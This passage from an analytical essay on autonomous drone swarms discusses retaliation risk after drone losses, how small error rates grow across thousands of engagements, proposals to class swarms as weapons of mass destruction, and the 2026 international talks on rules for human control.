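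Whether expendable drones make restraint easier or harder depends on how much less often each loss leads to retaliation and how many more losses there are. Nobody has measured the retaliation rates, so the percentages here are invented. Suppose that losing a crewed aircraft leads to a retaliatory strike 30% of the time, and losing a drone only 3% of the time. With 12 separate drone losses, the chance of at least one strike is 1 − 0.97¹² = 31%, about the same as for a single crewed aircraft. A state that sends drones where it would never have sent crews could reach 12 losses quickly.

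The calculation also treats each loss as a separate decision, but earlier losses may weaken or strengthen the response to the next one. Leaders can get used to losses, and one player in the wargames said dismissively that Predators had been lost before. But Lin-Greenberg expects repeated shootdowns to provoke a stronger response once they damage a state's ability to operate, which he expects to happen sooner in states with small fleets. Losing 100 drones would hurt an army with 300 far more than an army with 10,000.

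An opponent also has less reason to hold back if shooting down a drone rarely brings punishment, a result Lin-Greenberg reports from another of his wargames. Restraint after each incident can thus lead to more incidents. This feedback loop between two governments would operate even if every drone worked perfectly.

### Small error rates and thousands of engagements

The need for crews and pilots limits how many attacks a military can make in a day, and cheap drones remove much of that limit. The United States is buying more of them through programs such as Replicator and Drone Dominance. On the public record, in late 2026 it was further along in buying drones in large numbers than in showing that they could cooperate. Even without cooperation, more drones mean more exposure, the number of occasions on which something can go wrong.

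Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, and a person needs 30 seconds to check an engagement properly.

| Engagements | Expected wrong attacks, unchecked | Chance of at least one | Time needed to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99% | 41 hours 40 minutes |

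If the 5,000 engagements take place within an hour, five reviewers working without a break can check 600. If they catch 80% of the errors in those they check, about 4.5 of the five wrong attacks still happen, because most of them are among the 4,400 engagements nobody checked. Reviewers could approve targets in batches, but then one mistaken approval can send 50 drones.

The Patriot's error rate in 2003, which Scharre analyzed, depends heavily on the denominator. Two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. Divided by the 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew, the same two accidents come to about 1 in 20,000. Neither figure is the chance of an accident per encounter between a battery and a friendly aircraft, which would require knowing how often friendly aircraft came within range.

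Even an error rate of 1 in 20,000 could be dangerous in a swarm. If 500 armed drones over a front line each passed 20 friendly vehicles a day, there would be 10,000 encounters daily. At that error rate, the drones would attack one of their own side's vehicles about every two days, or about 15 times a month, compared with two such mistakes by the Patriot batteries in the whole campaign.

Average error rates can also mislead because shared software makes errors likely to cluster. Suppose one operation in 20 takes place in conditions that the recognition software misreads, perhaps a snowfall that makes buses look like trucks, and that 100 of its 5,000 attacks then go wrong. The average is still five wrong attacks per operation, but 95% of operations have none, and an army that ran ten trial operations would have a 60% chance of seeing no errors. A government can investigate five scattered mistakes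 and apologize for them, but a hundred wrong strikes within an hour would look deliberate to the people under attack.

### One lost drone and a mass attack

Lin-Greenberg's result is about the side that loses a drone. When a swarm attacks, the absence of a crew gives the people it hits no reason for restraint. If 50 soldiers die in their barracks, it hardly matters to their government whether the aircraft had pilots. That government would feel the same anger and the same wish to prevent another attack that led the teams whose crew had died to choose strikes.

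Cheap drones probably make restraint easier when they are watching or patrolling, or when the loss is small and isolated. They help much less once they kill people or threaten something a state cannot accept losing. A swarm could move from one situation to the other within minutes, since the same drones may patrol and attack.

Losing 100 drones at once would provoke little anger, since no crew would die and, at $2,000 each, the drones would cost $200,000, a twentieth of the price of a Predator. But an air defense that can destroy 100 drones at once is a serious military problem, so the practical motive to bomb it would be stronger. Lin-Greenberg's war games can't show whether that motive would be enough to cause a strike when the emotional one is weak.

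Johnson considers the most dangerous target, nuclear forces. He warns that a state may feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before a swarm destroys them, and that states may deploy unreliable and unverified autonomous weapons. His case is theoretical. The nearest real event is Operation Spiderweb in 2025, when Ukrainian drones attacked parked Russian bombers, including Tu-95s, a type that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon. That is some evidence against the worst fears, but it is only one case. The war was already more than three years old, and the attack targeted a small part of a large arsenal.

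Ukraine's attack is also doubtful evidence about swarming, although a photograph of it illustrates *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, an article from the British defense research institute RUSI. The article complains that people often cite swarming with little understanding of what is possible today. Kallenborn writes in *Swarming Drones* that Israel was the first to use a swarm in combat, in May 2021. He thinks that if swarms prove decisive, their spread could destabilize relations between states. No experiment like Lin-Greenberg's has yet tested how teams respond to losing a swarm or being attacked by one, so claims about swarms and escalation rest on reasoning from single drones.

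### How many people an armed swarm could kill

Perrow's most drastic advice was for systems that could kill hundreds of people in one failure, and Kallenborn argues that some swarms belong in that class. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, he proposes treating armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. By "fully autonomous" he means that the drones move and choose targets on their own.

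He reasons that such a swarm can pass any threshold for mass casualties, since its owner can always add drones. If half of 1,000 drones each killed one person, 500 people would die. This argument alone doesn't distinguish swarms from other weapons, because an army can also add rifles or artillery shells until they pass the threshold. A better reason to single out swarms is that they need fewer people. A massacre with 1,000 rifles needs many soldiers willing to shoot, some of whom may refuse, while one person could launch 1,000 autonomous drones. One software error could also misdirect all of them without any complex interaction between the drones.

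According to the summary of Kallenborn's talk, START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, drone swarms cannot effectively tell civilian targets from military ones because autonomous decision-making is limited and swarms are complex. He compares them with chemical weapons, with biological weapons that don't spread from person to person, and potentially with low-yield nuclear weapons. The claim about accuracy is too general, because recognizing a warship at sea, or a radar by its signal, is far easier than telling a fighter from a civilian in a city.

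Jack Watling, an analyst at the same British institute, expects cost to hold such weapons back. In RUSI's *Are drone swarms the future of aerial warfare?*, he says that drones that can pick out individuals, process the data, talk to each other and find their way around a city have many moving parts and are very expensive. His argument is reasonable for swarms that target individuals, but weaker for crude swarms that attack anyone in an area, because they need little of that equipment. Cost therefore gives people the least protection from users who take little care over whom they attack.

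Kallenborn himself notes that swarms are vulnerable to measures that disrupt their information, and that supplying a military with them takes a strong industrial base. A jammed swarm that crashes far from any town does little harm. But an attacker who expects jamming has a reason to let the drones choose targets without a link to a human operator, the kind of swarm Kallenborn fears.

### What the rules require of people

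The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." That judgment can come when someone chooses the weapon, the area and the kind of target, so no one has to approve each attack. The directive also calls for weapons that finish their engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and that otherwise stop or ask an operator. These limits reduce exposure because a swarm allowed to attack for ten minutes can make fewer mistakes than one allowed to attack for two hours. But the directive doesn't quantify "appropriate," so a commander could in good faith find one decision appropriate for 5,000 engagements.

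International rules are less settled. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that are indiscriminate or cause excessive suffering. Its 128 parties agreed by consensus on a text about autonomous weapons overnight on September 4 to 5, 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is not binding and that the United States had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

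Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the parts of the UN text that affirm that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and that restrict weapons that cannot comply. But in the final days of the talks, states including Russia and the United States got references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability removed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had supported these requirements in an August working paper and tied them to the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

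Predictability was the part of the draft closest to Perrow's complexity axis. A swarm with many unplanned interactions would have had trouble meeting such a requirement, however well each drone worked. Part of that requirement survives in the result that the expert group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to the automatic transcript, he said that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. If applied strictly, this would be hard to meet for a large swarm that nobody has flown against an opponent.

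The definition of an autonomous weapon also matters for swarms. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, described a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components. A whole swarm could count as one weapon under that wording. When the text was adopted, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A swarm that could choose its own targets would therefore be covered even if its owner planned to have a person approve each one.

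According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he also drew a distinction based on who identifies the target. If the people planning an attack have identified a particular formation, sending a weapon against it apparently doesn't make the weapon autonomous under the definition. If they give the weapon a category and it works out which objects belong to it, the definition applies. The definition would therefore cover an officer's order for a swarm to attack any military truck in a valley, but not an order to attack a column of ten trucks that a scout has found. This distinction follows exposure fairly well, because targeting ten known trucks limits the number of engagements, while targeting any truck in the valley doesn't.

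States already interpret the agreed text differently. Before it was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that human control need not be constant or direct in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the text allows autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits a person has authorized beforehand. If self-protection includes shooting back, a swarm under fire could start killing people without a new human decision, and its owner would lose the option of quietly accepting its losses. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control. Austria said the outcome remained well below its expectations.

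In November 2026, the treaty's review conference gave the experts two years to work out an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations refused the word "negotiate," and the parties settled on "develop," according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A majority wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pressed for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people.

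A binding agreement could cap how many attacks may follow from one human decision. If 1 attack in 1,000 is wrong, a cap of 20 would leave a 2% chance of at least one wrong attack before a person had to decide again. An army that wants to use 5,000 drones in an hour would need 250 decisions, about one every 14 seconds, and would probably regard the cap as a ban on mass drone attacks.
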